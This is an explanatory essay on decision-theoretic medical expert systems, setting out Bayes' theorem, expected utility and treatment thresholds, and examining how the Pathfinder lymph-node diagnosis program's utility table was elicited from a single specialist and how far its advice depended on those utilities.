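# Decision-theoretic medical expert systems and the utilities they encode

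## How probabilities and utilities produce medical advice

A medical expert system is a computer program that uses specialist knowledge about an area of medicine to suggest diagnoses, tests or treatments. Researchers have built such programs since the 1960s, and some are based on decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. An early one, written around 1970, advised on sudden kidney failure, and a later one, Pathfinder, helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. These programs combine the probability of each disease with a number for how good or bad each outcome would be, called its utility. The probabilities can come from medical knowledge, but the utilities have to come from a person because they describe what somebody wants.

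### Probability as degree of belief

In decision theory, a probability is a person's degree of belief that an event will occur, from 0 (certain it won't) to 1 (certain it will) (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992, *Toward Normative Expert Systems*). This is broader than the familiar idea of probability as a frequency, such as how often a coin lands heads over many tosses. Doctors need the broader definition because they usually want the probability of something that happens once, such as this patient having tuberculosis today. The number depends on what the person knows, so someone who learns that a coin is weighted will revise their probability of heads. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (Albert, 1978) called this view "very controversial", but builders of expert systems had few alternatives. Pathfinder needed more than 14,000 probabilities, some of them around one in a million, and nobody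 had measured most of them. Its builders obtained them by elicitation, which means putting structured questions to an expert.

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief when evidence comes in:

probability of disease given the finding = (probability of the finding given the disease × prior probability of the disease) ÷ overall probability of the finding

In an example from Albert, a doctor thinks, from the history and examination, that a patient has a 0.5 chance of active tuberculosis. The doctor also estimates that the skin test is positive in 95% of people with active disease and 80% of people without it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after a positive test is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.40), or about 0.54. It rises only slightly because most people without active disease also test positive. Heckerman and colleagues report that physicians find it easier to judge how often a disease produces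 a finding than how often a finding signals the disease, and the theorem uses the first judgment to calculate the second. A program that does this for every disease it covers produces a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, here with a probability for each.

### Utility and expected utility

To turn probabilities into advice, a program needs utilities. A utility is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is to a particular person, on a scale that lets it be combined with probabilities.

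Albert illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when there is a 50% chance of rain. Staying dry under the umbrella has a utility of 1, as does a dry walk without it. Carrying the umbrella unnecessarily has a utility of 0.9, and getting wet has a utility of 0. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 for taking the umbrella and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 for leaving it. Decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which here is taking the umbrella.

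A common scale for health utilities sets full health at 1 and death at 0. An analyst can place other health states on it with a standard gamble, in which people state the highest risk of immediate death they would accept to escape a state. If someone would accept a risk of at most 0.20 to be rid of a serious illness, the illness has a utility of 0.80 for that person. The loss in utility from full health, 0.20, equals the highest risk of death the person would accept.

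John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices obey a handful of principles must choose the option with the highest average utility. One of these principles is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Heckerman and colleagues defend it with the "money pump" argument. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and so end up with A again and less money.

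Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out in a 1999 commentary, *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, that applying the principles requires a decision maker to rank every situation that could follow from a choice, which is often hard in medicine. They add that people understand probabilities poorly and have trouble measuring their own utilities. The theory also has a limit that its defenders accept. The principles require a person's preferences to be consistent but don't determine what those preferences should be, so two people can both be consistent and still assign very different utilities to the same outcome.

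### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

The number of possible combinations of findings rises exponentially with the number of findings, so the arithmetic grows quickly in a real medical field. A Bayesian network (called a "belief network" in older papers) keeps it manageable. It is a graph of uncertain variables, with arrows showing which depend directly on which, and a program uses it to compute probabilities from observations. An influence diagram adds decisions and utilities to a Bayesian network, so that a program can use it to recommend an action. Jensen and Nielsen (2011) trace Bayesian networks to Judea Pearl's work of 1988 and influence diagrams to Ronald Howard and James Matheson, who proposed them in 1981 as a compact way of writing decision trees.

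In a small influence diagram, one circle represents the patient's disease, which is either mononucleosis, a benign infection, or Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph nodes that can look like mononucleosis under the microscope. An arrow runs from this circle to a second one for the microscopic findings, because the disease influences what the pathologist sees. The two circles and the arrow between them form a Bayesian network. A square represents the decision to treat for Hodgkin's disease now or wait, and a diamond represents the utility. An arrow from the findings to the square means that the doctor knows the findings before deciding. No arrow runs from the disease to the square, because nobody knows the disease for certain at that point. Arrows run to the diamond from both the disease and the decision, because the outcome depends on both. The diamond contains a table of four utilities,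 one for each pairing of disease and action.

To evaluate the diagram, a program computes the probability of each disease given the findings, uses these probabilities to average the utilities of treating and of waiting, and recommends the option with the higher average. Someone's preferences enter only through the utility table in the diamond.

### The treatment threshold

With just two diseases and two actions, the whole calculation shrinks to a single cut-off. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived it in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the steps. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Then:

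- expected utility of treating = p × U(treated, diseased) + (1 − p) × U(treated, healthy)
- expected utility of not treating = p × U(untreated, diseased) + (1 − p) × U(untreated, healthy)

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, which is U(treated, diseased) minus U(untreated, diseased). Let H be the harm of treating someone who doesn't, which is U(untreated, healthy) minus U(treated, healthy). Subtract the second line from the first and what remains is p × B − (1 − p) × H. Treatment is the better choice when this is positive, that is, when

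p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which acting has higher expected utility than not acting. Djulbegovic and colleagues write it as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H). The same formula applies to the umbrella. On Albert's numbers, carrying it needlessly loses 0.1 in utility and having it in the rain gains 1, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%.

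The formula is short because it relies on several assumptions, which Gouvernet and colleagues list: the patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, an effective treatment exists, and the physician must decide while still unsure. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a test, which replaces the single cut-off with two. The physician withholds treatment below the lower cut-off, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

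Utilities must also stay fixed while the probability varies. Djulbegovic and colleagues show a case where this fails. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding a new clot, which is also the event that treatment is meant to prevent, so a careless analysis counts it twice, as both the disease and the bad outcome.

Their other complaint is that the original model did not explicitly account for how much a particular patient minds a treatment's harms compared with the harms of the disease. They added a weight for this. In their version, the threshold rises in proportion to this weight, so a patient who minds the side effects twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before treatment makes sense.

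### Two patients with the same probability

Heckerman and colleagues describe a pathologist who, after reviewing a case, gives mononucleosis a probability of 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease 0.1. The decision is whether the patient should start treatment for Hodgkin's now or wait for clearer signs. Waiting lowers the chance of long-term survival if the disease is Hodgkin's, but the treatment is highly invasive and useless if the disease is mononucleosis.

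The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose patients A and B both consider missing Hodgkin's disease, rather than treating it promptly, as bad as an added 0.20 probability of death. Patient A rates needless treatment at 0.01 on the same scale, and patient B, who dreads it more, rates it at 0.04.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from missing Hodgkin's disease | 0.20 | 0.20 |
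| Loss from needless treatment | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Treatment threshold | 0.01 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.048 | 0.04 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.167 |
| Expected loss if treated now | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 |
| Expected loss if waiting | 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020 | 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020 |
| Advice at a probability of 0.1 | Treat | Wait |

A and B get different advice even though the probabilities and the rule are the same. A program that used only A's utilities would advise B to accept treatment, lowering B's expected utility by 0.036 − 0.020 = 0.016, which is as bad as an extra 1.6% risk of immediate death. Giving A the advice that suits B would lower A's expected utility by 0.011.

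The two patients' different utilities lead to different recommendations only when the probability of Hodgkin's disease is between 0.048 and 0.167. Both should wait at lower probabilities and accept treatment at higher ones. Analysts look for such ranges with a sensitivity analysis, in which they repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible values of a number and see whether the recommendation changes. Albert describes the method for uncertain probabilities, and it works just as well for utilities.

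### From Bayes to rules and back

The idea of doing all this by computer dates back almost to the arrival of computers in medicine. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, split the physician's task into steps, which Fieschi and Gouvernet summarised forty years later in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*. The physician first uses logic to find the diagnoses compatible with the symptoms, then uses Bayes' theorem to give each a probability, and finally picks the action with the highest expected utility.

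Many of the programs that followed left out utilities. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, researchers built systems for heart disease, acute abdominal pain and other conditions on what Heckerman and colleagues call the simple-Bayes model. It assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that, once the disease is known, one finding gives no information about another. Several of these programs diagnosed more accurately than experienced physicians. But Albert noticed that such programs often stopped at the most likely disease, which amounts to giving every diagnosis the same utility, as if missing a cancer were no worse than missing a cold. G. Anthony Gorry's kidney-failure program did include utilities. In *Decision analysis and clinical judgment* (1973), Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues argued that decision analysis closely resembles what expert clinicians already do informally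 and often cannot put into words.

Critics soon attacked the simple-Bayes programs as small and unrealistic. One group found that accuracy fell markedly as the number of findings grew, and attributed this to the independence assumption. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, adds that there was a lack of data good enough to estimate the probabilities. According to Fieschi and Gouvernet, artificial intelligence researchers largely set numerical formalism aside in favour of symbolic reasoning between 1975 and 1985.

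The best-known product of that turn was MYCIN, a program for blood infections and meningitis. It used if–then rules, each with a certainty factor between −1 and 1 for how far the "if" part should raise or lower belief in the "then" part. Heckerman and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with a rule linking peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining, to appendicitis. If the patient also has vaginal bleeding, that points to a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, which would explain the peritonitis by itself. Appendicitis then becomes less likely even as peritonitis becomes more likely, so a rule that always raises belief in appendicitis when peritonitis is present gets this case wrong.

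Heckerman also proved that certainty factors were largely a restatement of probability. When they are rewritten in terms of how much more often a finding occurs with a disease than without it, the formula for combining rules with a shared conclusion matches the odds form of Bayes' theorem, and the remaining formulas approximate the rules of probability. The scheme still assumed independence, and with more than two competing diseases it needed a stronger independence assumption than the simple-Bayes programs did. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) attributes a renewed interest in decision theory to analyses of this sort and to more workable ways of representing and computing with probabilities. Bayesian networks let a builder include the dependencies that matter and leave out the rest.

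### Whose utilities?

Researchers also returned to decision theory because a traditional expert system imitates the expert, errors included. Heckerman and colleagues borrow two terms from decision analysts and psychologists. Normative behaviour follows the rules of probability and expected utility, and descriptive behaviour is what people do unaided. The two often differ. For example, physicians often forget how rare a disease is when they interpret a finding. So the Pathfinder team set out to build what they called a normative expert system, which combines the expert's assessments using probability and decision theory instead of imitating the expert's reasoning.

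This argument is good for probabilities but much weaker for utilities. If an expert misjudges how often a disease produces a finding, enough cases will eventually expose the mistake, but no number of cases can show that 0.01 is the wrong disutility for needless treatment. That value can be wrong only for a particular person, and a system that calculates correctly will still base its recommendation on it, whether or not it reflects the patient's own preferences.

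Djulbegovic and colleagues say that above the threshold "a decision-maker (physician or patient)" should choose treatment. It matters which of them decides, because a physician who applied patient A's utilities would treat both A and B. Heckerman and colleagues say the decision maker is the patient, because the pathologist only provides information and patients' preferences may differ dramatically. They expected that assessing the utilities of every patient whose case went through the system would be "extremely time consuming and expensive". A builder without the time or money to do this had to get the utilities from someone other than the patient.

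## How Pathfinder's utilities were obtained

Pathfinder's utilities came from a single doctor, Bharat Nathwani, a specialist in lymph-node disease at the University of Southern California. He started the project in 1983 with his colleague Keung-Chi Ng and three Stanford researchers, David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Larry Fagan. Nathwani also supplied most of the program's medical knowledge, and his co-authors usually call him "the expert".

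### The program and its users

When a doctor suspects disease in a patient's lymph nodes, a surgeon can remove one for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. The patient's doctors then act on the pathologist's diagnosis. Most pathologists examine tissue from every part of the body and find lymph nodes especially hard to diagnose. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas in which specialists had to change the general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in as many as 65% of cases. They built Pathfinder to narrow the gap between general pathologists and specialists.

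The program covers more than 60 diseases: 25 benign ones, 9 Hodgkin's lymphomas, 18 other lymphomas and 10 cancers that have spread from elsewhere in the body. It can use more than 130 findings, about 100 of them visible under the microscope. A pathologist enters a few findings, and Pathfinder calculates a probability for each disease and recommends what to look for next. This repeats until the pathologist is satisfied. Heckerman (1991) works through a case in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* in which the pathologist first reports three findings about the follicles (round clusters of immune cells), including that they fill more than 90% of the tissue. Pathfinder then recommends checking for monocytoid cells, another type of immune cell. When the pathologist reports that these are prominent, only one disease remains possible, the early phase of AIDS.

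The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a commercial version, Intellipath, in 1988. It came with a videodisc of images to help users recognise the findings, and by 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it.

Several specialists helped define the program's vocabulary. One described Sternberg-Reed cells, the giant cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, as "rare" when a 4-square-centimetre section contained one to five of them, and another when it contained one to ten. Four specialists debated such differences, and Nathwani decided when they couldn't agree. But the team questioned only Nathwani about the utilities.

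### The table of diseases and diagnoses

Early versions of Pathfinder had no utilities. They recommended whichever finding would provide the most information, which amounts to treating every disease as equally serious and every test as equally expensive. In *Update on the Pathfinder Project*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1989) call that assumption "highly inaccurate" for lymph nodes and describe the table of utilities that replaced it.

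The table has an entry u(dj, dk) for every pair of diseases, giving the utility of having disease j and being diagnosed with disease k. The diagnosis is correct when j and k are the same and mistaken otherwise. For mistaken diagnoses, the order of the two diseases matters, as these examples from the team's papers show.

| Patient has | Diagnosis | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | Cat-scratch disease, which antibiotics cure | Several weeks of unnecessary antibiotics |
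| Hodgkin's disease | Hodgkin's disease | Immediate radiotherapy and chemotherapy, with a 90% chance of cure |
| Hodgkin's disease | Viral infection | No treatment until major symptoms appear, when the chance of cure is below 20% |
| Mononucleosis | Hodgkin's disease | Unnecessary radiotherapy and chemotherapy, with probable sterility and a higher risk of other cancers |

Once the program has a probability for each disease, it can use the table to calculate how good each possible diagnosis would be for the patient:

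expected utility of diagnosis k = sum over all diseases j of p(dj) × u(dj, dk)

Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, list what influences an entry: the patient's life expectancy, the pain of the disease and its treatment, the psychological trauma to the patient and family, and the cost of treatment and disability. Some of these depend on facts that a pathologist lacks, such as how far Hodgkin's disease has spread, which affects its treatment. Heckerman says that he and Nathwani averaged over whatever would be unknown at the time of diagnosis. Each entry therefore combines a medical forecast with a preference about the forecast outcomes.

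### One representative patient

The team held that the utilities should be the patient's, but they filled the table with Nathwani's, which he gave by imagining himself ill. Heckerman and colleagues describe these as the utilities of "one representative patient".

Heckerman says he chose Nathwani because Nathwani knew what tends to follow from correct and incorrect diagnoses, and because the two men already worked well together. Neither reason suggests that Nathwani's preferences resembled those of patients. Heckerman partly conceded this in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), the online copy of a 1988 workshop paper, where he suggested that future experiments use an expert clinician, who might have better insight into what a "typical" patient wants.

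Heckerman also reported that Nathwani's first answers differed from a typical patient's because Nathwani was a specialist. Experts like to distinguish between diseases even when the treatment and outlook are the same, because this helps research and so benefits future patients. They also feel professional embarrassment over wrong diagnoses and worry about legal liability. These concerns make a mistake seem worse to the doctor than it is for the patient. Heckerman asked Nathwani to ignore them and answer as if he himself had the disease.

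### Dollars, micromorts and a magic pill

The outcomes in the table range from a nuisance to probable death. They must all be on one scale because Pathfinder sometimes has to weigh a large chance of a small loss against a small chance of a large one. In Heckerman's example, a patient with a 0.001 probability of syphilis may prefer to take antibiotics just in case.

A standard gamble can put serious outcomes on such a scale, but it works badly for minor ones. Few people could say whether they would accept a 3-in-a-million or a 30-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a course of antibiotics, though most could say roughly what they would pay. The team therefore asked about minor outcomes in dollars and converted the answers into risks of death.

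Earlier attempts at this conversion led to absurd results. For example, if someone wanted $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, and the price always rose in proportion to the risk, that person would accept certain death for $10 million. Ronald Howard, the decision analyst who helped invent influence diagrams, published a model in 1980 that avoids this result. In his model, the amount a person would pay to avoid a risk, or would want for accepting it, is proportional to the risk only when the risk is small, typically below 1 in 1,000. For larger risks the amount is no longer proportional, and beyond some probability of death no amount of money is enough.

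A person's small-risk value of life is the amount they would pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by that risk. Someone who would pay $20 to escape a one-in-a-million chance of death has a small-risk value of life of $20 million. This value applies only to small risks, and the person would not sell their life for that amount.

To find the rate at which Nathwani would trade money for safety, the team first asked what he would pay to avoid chances of death ranging from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. His payments were roughly proportional to the risks. Dividing each payment by its risk gave figures that agreed to within a factor of 2, with a median of $20 million in 1988 dollars. This is equivalent to $20 per micromort, Howard's unit for a one-in-a-million chance of death.

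For minor outcomes, the team asked what he would pay to escape them, for instance to be spared a two-week course of antibiotics. An answer of $100 is equivalent to 100 ÷ 20 = 5 micromorts, and the utility of the outcome is

1 − 0.000005 = 0.999995

The team assessed grave outcomes with a standard gamble, which didn't require putting a dollar value on them. For example, Nathwani imagined that he had Hodgkin's disease and that a pathologist had mistaken it for mononucleosis. He then imagined a magic pill that would cure him with probability 1 − p and kill him immediately and painlessly with probability p. He named the value of p at which he wouldn't care whether he took the pill or stayed as he was, and the utility of the outcome was 1 − p. Answers to such gambles have their own biases.

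The resulting scale extends to very large losses. In Heckerman's 1988 test cases, patients who received the best available diagnosis lost an average of 205,804 micromorts of utility. In Nathwani's judgment, having the disease was on average about as bad as facing a 20% chance of immediate death.

### From 3,600 entries to a few hundred

With about 60 diseases, the table has roughly 3,600 entries (60 × 60), too many to ask about one at a time. Nathwani first sorted the diseases into 36 groups whose members had the same treatment and outlook, which reduced the table to 1,296 entries (36 × 36).

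He and Heckerman then broke many of these down into reusable parts, such as how bad a disease is when treated correctly, how bad it is to delay the right treatment, and how bad a treatment is for someone who doesn't need it. Once Nathwani had said how bad it was to take antibiotics needlessly, they could use the same number wherever a mistaken diagnosis led to needless antibiotics. This avoided more than 80% of the direct questions, leaving fewer than about 260 of the 1,296. The method assumes that the parts add up, and therefore that unnecessary chemotherapy, for example, is equally bad whatever disease the patient really has, but it could be worse for someone already weakened by another disease.

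Heckerman's 1988 paper describes the order of the questions in an earlier, smaller version of the exercise. Nathwani first ranked the diseases by how bad each would be if correctly diagnosed, then assigned each a number. He changed the ranking substantially as he assigned the numbers, and about halfway through he exclaimed, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" Finally, he assessed each misdiagnosis by taking the most similar entry he had already completed and adjusting it for the differences. For example, if a patient with sinus hyperplasia, a benign condition, is misdiagnosed with cat-scratch disease, the only difference from a correct diagnosis is that the patient takes unnecessary antibiotics. Nathwani said he would pay $100 to avoid them, so Heckerman converted the $100 to micromorts and subtracted the result from the utility of the correct diagnosis.

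Nathwani's ranking may have changed because putting a price on each outcome made him more careful, as he himself thought. The change also means that he had no settled order of preference before the exercise, even though he had spent his career on these diseases and was only being asked about his own preferences. A patient hearing of the diseases for the first time would probably have even less settled views.

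The full utility table took about 60 hours to build. Heckerman and Nathwani report that the better of their two probability models, for which Nathwani supplied almost 14,000 probabilities, took about 85 hours. On average, a utility therefore took far longer to obtain than a probability.

The shortcuts also helped to remove the biases. Diseases in the same group have the same utilities, so confusing two of them loses no utility, even if a researcher would like to tell them apart. When Nathwani built an entry from a disease, a delay and a treatment, none of these parts included a doctor's embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit. Where he gave a number directly, the only safeguard was his own effort to think like a patient. The published accounts don't compare his answers before and after he made that effort, so it's unclear how much it changed them.

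### How stable the numbers were

The 1988 exercise and the later one used the same expert and the same kinds of question, so comparing them is a rough test of whether the method gives the same answer twice.

| | 1988 paper | Later table |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 51 | About 60 |
| Entries before grouping | 2,601 | About 3,600 |
| Groups | 26 | 36 |
| Entries after grouping | 676 | 1,296 |
| Time taken | About 20 hours | About 60 hours |
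| Nathwani's median small-risk value of life | $10 million | $20 million |
| $100 expressed in micromorts | 10 | 5 |

The median doubled between the two sessions, and the later accounts give the new figure without explaining the change. Heckerman reports that the answers fitted Howard's model to within a factor of 2 in both sessions. Nathwani's answers were therefore about as consistent within each session as between them.

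The doubling halved the loss from every outcome Nathwani had priced in dollars, such as taking antibiotics. It did not affect the outcomes he judged with the magic pill, because those answers were already risks of death. Minor harms thus counted half as much as before relative to major ones.

This can change the advice, as the syphilis example shows. Suppose that treating a patient with syphilis saves 8,000 micromorts, an invented figure. If unnecessary antibiotics do 5 micromorts of harm, the treatment threshold is 5 ÷ 8,005, or about 0.0006, and a patient with a 0.001 probability of syphilis should take them. If they do 10 micromorts of harm, the threshold is about 0.0012 and the same patient should not. Heckerman (2023) points out in *Heckerthoughts* that most people can't tell whether their degree of belief is 0.601 or 0.599, and that decisions usually don't depend on such small differences.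 Small differences in utilities don't change the decision for most patients either, because their probabilities are far from any threshold, but a factor of 2 is a much larger difference than the one he describes.

The team's questions also didn't match Howard's model, in which payments are typically proportional to risk when the risk is below 1 in 1,000. The questions covered risks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. At $20 million, avoiding a 1-in-20 chance of death would be worth $1 million, more than many people could pay. Nathwani's answers stayed roughly proportional at risks where the model allows them to depart from proportion, so they provide little evidence about the tiny risks, of a few in a million, to which the team applied the result. The model also allows the small-risk value of life to be calculated from how a person trades spending against length of life, what they could earn on their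 savings, and their attitude to risk. The team didn't use this method because Nathwani found it easy to give the value directly, but using both would have provided a check.

Another problem is that Nathwani was healthy. Heckerman and Nathwani say in a footnote that $20 per micromort applies to him when he is well, and that they used it as an approximation for when he is ill. Illness could raise or lower the rate. A dying person might pay almost anything for a better chance of survival, having little other use for the money, or might pay less because there is less life left to protect.

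### Was $20 million a reasonable figure?

Government agencies that decide how much to spend on safety use a similar number, the value of a statistical life. If a million people would each pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report from the Administrative Conference of the United States, gives ranges well below Nathwani's figure. According to the report, recent reviews of valuation studies supported values between $1.6 million and $8.5 million. A survey by the economist Kip Viscusi found plausible grounds for values from $600,000, for people who choose to take high risks, to $7 million, for remote risks that people haven't chosen. These ranges come from research and are not values adopted by a particular agency.

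Nathwani's $20 million is more than twice the top of the range from the reviews and more than 12 times the bottom. At the bottom of that range, a micromort is worth $1.60, so $100 is equivalent to about 63 micromorts, compared with 5 at Nathwani's figure.

The gap doesn't prove that Nathwani's utilities were unrepresentative. Richer people will generally pay more to avoid both a risk of death and a course of antibiotics. A patient who would pay only $25 to avoid the antibiotics, and who values a micromort at $5, would also rate them at 5 micromorts, as Nathwani did. The utility of such an outcome depends on the ratio between the two payments, and a specialist's ratio could be typical even if his income isn't.

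This defence fails for the cost of tests. Pathfinder subtracts the cost of looking for a finding from the expected benefit, and Heckerman and colleagues converted those costs from dollars to micromorts at the same rate. A $100 test has the same price for everyone who has to pay for it. At $20 per micromort, it's worth doing if it improves the patient's expected utility by more than 5 micromorts, but at $5 per micromort the improvement has to be more than 20. Nathwani's rate therefore makes expensive tests look more worthwhile than they would to a patient with less money.

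### What a healthy specialist can stand for

The strongest case for using Nathwani as the source of the utilities is that he knew the consequences of a misdiagnosis. Someone who doesn't know that missing a case of Hodgkin's disease cuts the chance of cure from 90% to below 20% can't give a sensible answer to the magic-pill question. But the answer also depends on how much a patient values the years they would have before the disease killed them. A patient with missed Hodgkin's disease and a 20% chance of cure, who cares only about surviving it, would accept a pill with up to an 80% chance of killing them, since their chance of survival would be no lower. A patient who also values those years would refuse a pill that dangerous. Nathwani knew the survival figures better than almost any patient, but he had no special knowledge of how much those years would matter to someone else.

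Heckerman acknowledges that a patient's age, gender and health are likely to affect their utilities. Sterility, a likely result of treatment for Hodgkin's disease, may be a disaster for someone of 25 who wants children and hardly matter to someone of 75. *On fates comparable to death* (Howard, 1984) extended Howard's earlier work to severe lifelong disability and introduced "microdisability" values alongside micromort values. Pathfinder instead measured all harms in micromorts, so Nathwani had to judge what risk of death was equivalent to each lasting harm.

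Imagining himself ill could remove some of Nathwani's professional biases, but it couldn't make his preferences typical. At best, it produced the utilities he himself would have as a patient. The clinician whom Heckerman suggested for future work might have been better at predicting what most patients want, but even an accurate prediction would give only an average, which may suit few individual patients. To know whether Nathwani's table was close enough, the team would have had to ask patients the same questions, and such measurements do find differences between patients and doctors.

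The team replied that asking every patient would take too long and cost too much. Nathwani's table had taken 60 hours even though he already knew the diseases, and a patient would first have to learn what they involve. Asking would also sometimes be impossible, because surgeons may need a diagnosis while the patient is under anaesthetic, and the team hoped Pathfinder would help in those cases too.

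This reply is convincing for the full table but less so for a single patient. Once the findings have narrowed the possibilities to two groups of diseases, the choice between them depends on only four entries, which a doctor could explain and ask the patient about in far less than 60 hours. The team instead kept Nathwani's utilities and let Pathfinder recommend only further findings to look for, not a diagnosis, because they had found that these recommendations hardly changed when the utilities did.

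## Which of Pathfinder's recommendations depended on the utilities

Pathfinder can use Nathwani's utilities to calculate which disease to diagnose and which finding to look for next. The team kept only the advice on findings because it seemed to depend much less on the utilities. Their evidence was an informal study, and a worked example shows that advice on findings can depend on the utilities too.

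### Choosing a diagnosis

Some diagnoses need no utilities. In the consultation that ended with a diagnosis of the early phase of AIDS, the reported findings ruled out every other disease, and Heckerman and colleagues describe such a diagnosis as a consequence of logic. More often, several diseases remain possible, and naming one is a decision because the patient's other doctors will base the treatment on it.

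Pathfinder uses the table of utilities to calculate the expected utility of every possible diagnosis, given the findings reported so far (φ). The best diagnosis, dx(φ), is the one with the highest expected utility.

The best diagnosis need not be the most probable disease. Patients A and B, from the invented example in the first section, both have a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease and a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis. At those probabilities, A should accept treatment for Hodgkin's disease and B should wait. If the doctors treat whatever disease the pathologist names, the best diagnosis is therefore Hodgkin's disease for A and mononucleosis for B. But an oncologist who read "Hodgkin's disease" on A's report could not tell whether its probability was 10% or 99%.

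### Why the team withheld diagnoses

Heckerman and colleagues found the recommended diagnoses "somewhat sensitive" to the utilities. Replacing values that suited one patient with values that suited another could change the recommendation significantly, though they don't say how many cases they tried or which diagnoses changed. The result is unsurprising because Pathfinder gives two patients with the same findings the same probabilities, so only their utilities can make their best diagnoses differ. The team therefore had Pathfinder show the probability of each disease without recommending a diagnosis.

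They also hoped this would change how doctors communicate. In the short term, they wanted pathologists to state their uncertainty as probabilities. In the long term, they imagined the patient, pathologist, surgeon, oncologist and other doctors involved deciding on treatment together in the terms of decision theory. An expanded Pathfinder could contain a decision model they all shared, in which the pathologist could supply the probabilities and the patient the utilities. The team thought this division of labour was right in principle.

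Although Pathfinder withheld a diagnosis, preferences still affected the one the pathologist made. A pathologist who gets a list of probabilities from Pathfinder still has to write a report, which by custom says that the patient has disease x. Choosing one disease when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 means weighing one possible mistake against the other, even if the pathologist doesn't think of it that way. The pathologist does this without elicited utilities, and may be influenced by the professional embarrassment and fear of lawsuits that Heckerman had asked Nathwani to set aside. Under the team's policy, the patient's preferences count only if the pathologist passes on the probabilities and the other doctors discuss them with the patient, which the program couldn't ensure.

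### Choosing the next finding

Pathfinder calculates as if the pathologist will look for just one more finding and then make a diagnosis, and it repeats the calculation after the pathologist reports the result. Gorry and Octo Barnett introduced this shortcut, known as the myopic approximation, in 1968. An ideal program would compare complete plans for examining the tissue, in which each result determines what the pathologist looks for next and when to stop. But for n unreported findings there are more than 2ⁿ such plans. With 100 findings that is over 10³⁰, too many to compare.

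For each finding f that the pathologist could look for, the program goes through these steps:

1. It takes each possible result in turn and calculates the new probability of every disease. Let φ′ stand for the earlier findings plus this result.
2. It works out the best diagnosis on the new probabilities, dx(φ′), and its expected utility.
3. It subtracts the expected utility of keeping the old diagnosis, dx(φ), also on the new probabilities. The difference is the gain from knowing the result.
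4. It averages the gains over all the possible results, weighted by how probable each result is.

The average is the value of information, which is how much the observation is expected to improve the decision:

value of information of f = sum over results of p(φ′ | φ) × [eu(dx(φ′) | φ′) − eu(dx(φ) | φ′)]

net value of information = value of information − cost of observing f

Here eu(d | φ′) is the expected utility of diagnosis d given φ′. The bracketed term is never negative, because dx(φ′) is by definition the best diagnosis under the new probabilities. It is zero if the result doesn't change the best diagnosis. A finding therefore has value only if at least one of its possible results would change the diagnosis, however much it might add to the pathologist's knowledge.

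The cost covers money, delay and the tedium of looking. Subtracting it is exact only for people whose attitude to a gamble stays the same when every outcome improves or worsens by the same amount, and Heckerman assumes this is approximately true. The program recommends the findings with the highest net value. If none is above zero, it suggests that the pathologist stop and make a diagnosis. The advice the team kept therefore covers when to stop as well as what to look for.

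Looking only one step ahead can make the program stop too early. Heckerman and colleagues point out that two findings may be worth observing together even when neither is worth observing alone. Gorry and Barnett found that looking only one step ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. The Pathfinder team had not run a similar experiment, but they report that the program's questions almost always impressed Nathwani.

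### The informal study

The team tested how much Pathfinder's advice on findings depended on the utilities by making a second version with a far cruder table. It gave a utility of 1 when the disease and the diagnosis were both benign or both malignant, and 0 otherwise. Confusing two cancers or two infections therefore carried no penalty, and mistaking a cancer for an infection was as bad as the reverse.

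The two versions often made similar recommendations about what to look for. The team concluded that this advice was insensitive to the utilities, and that one representative patient's table would work for all patients. They suggested that this may be because the advice depends on more factors than a diagnosis does. A diagnosis depends only on probabilities and utilities, whereas the net value of information also depends on how informative the finding is and what it costs to observe.

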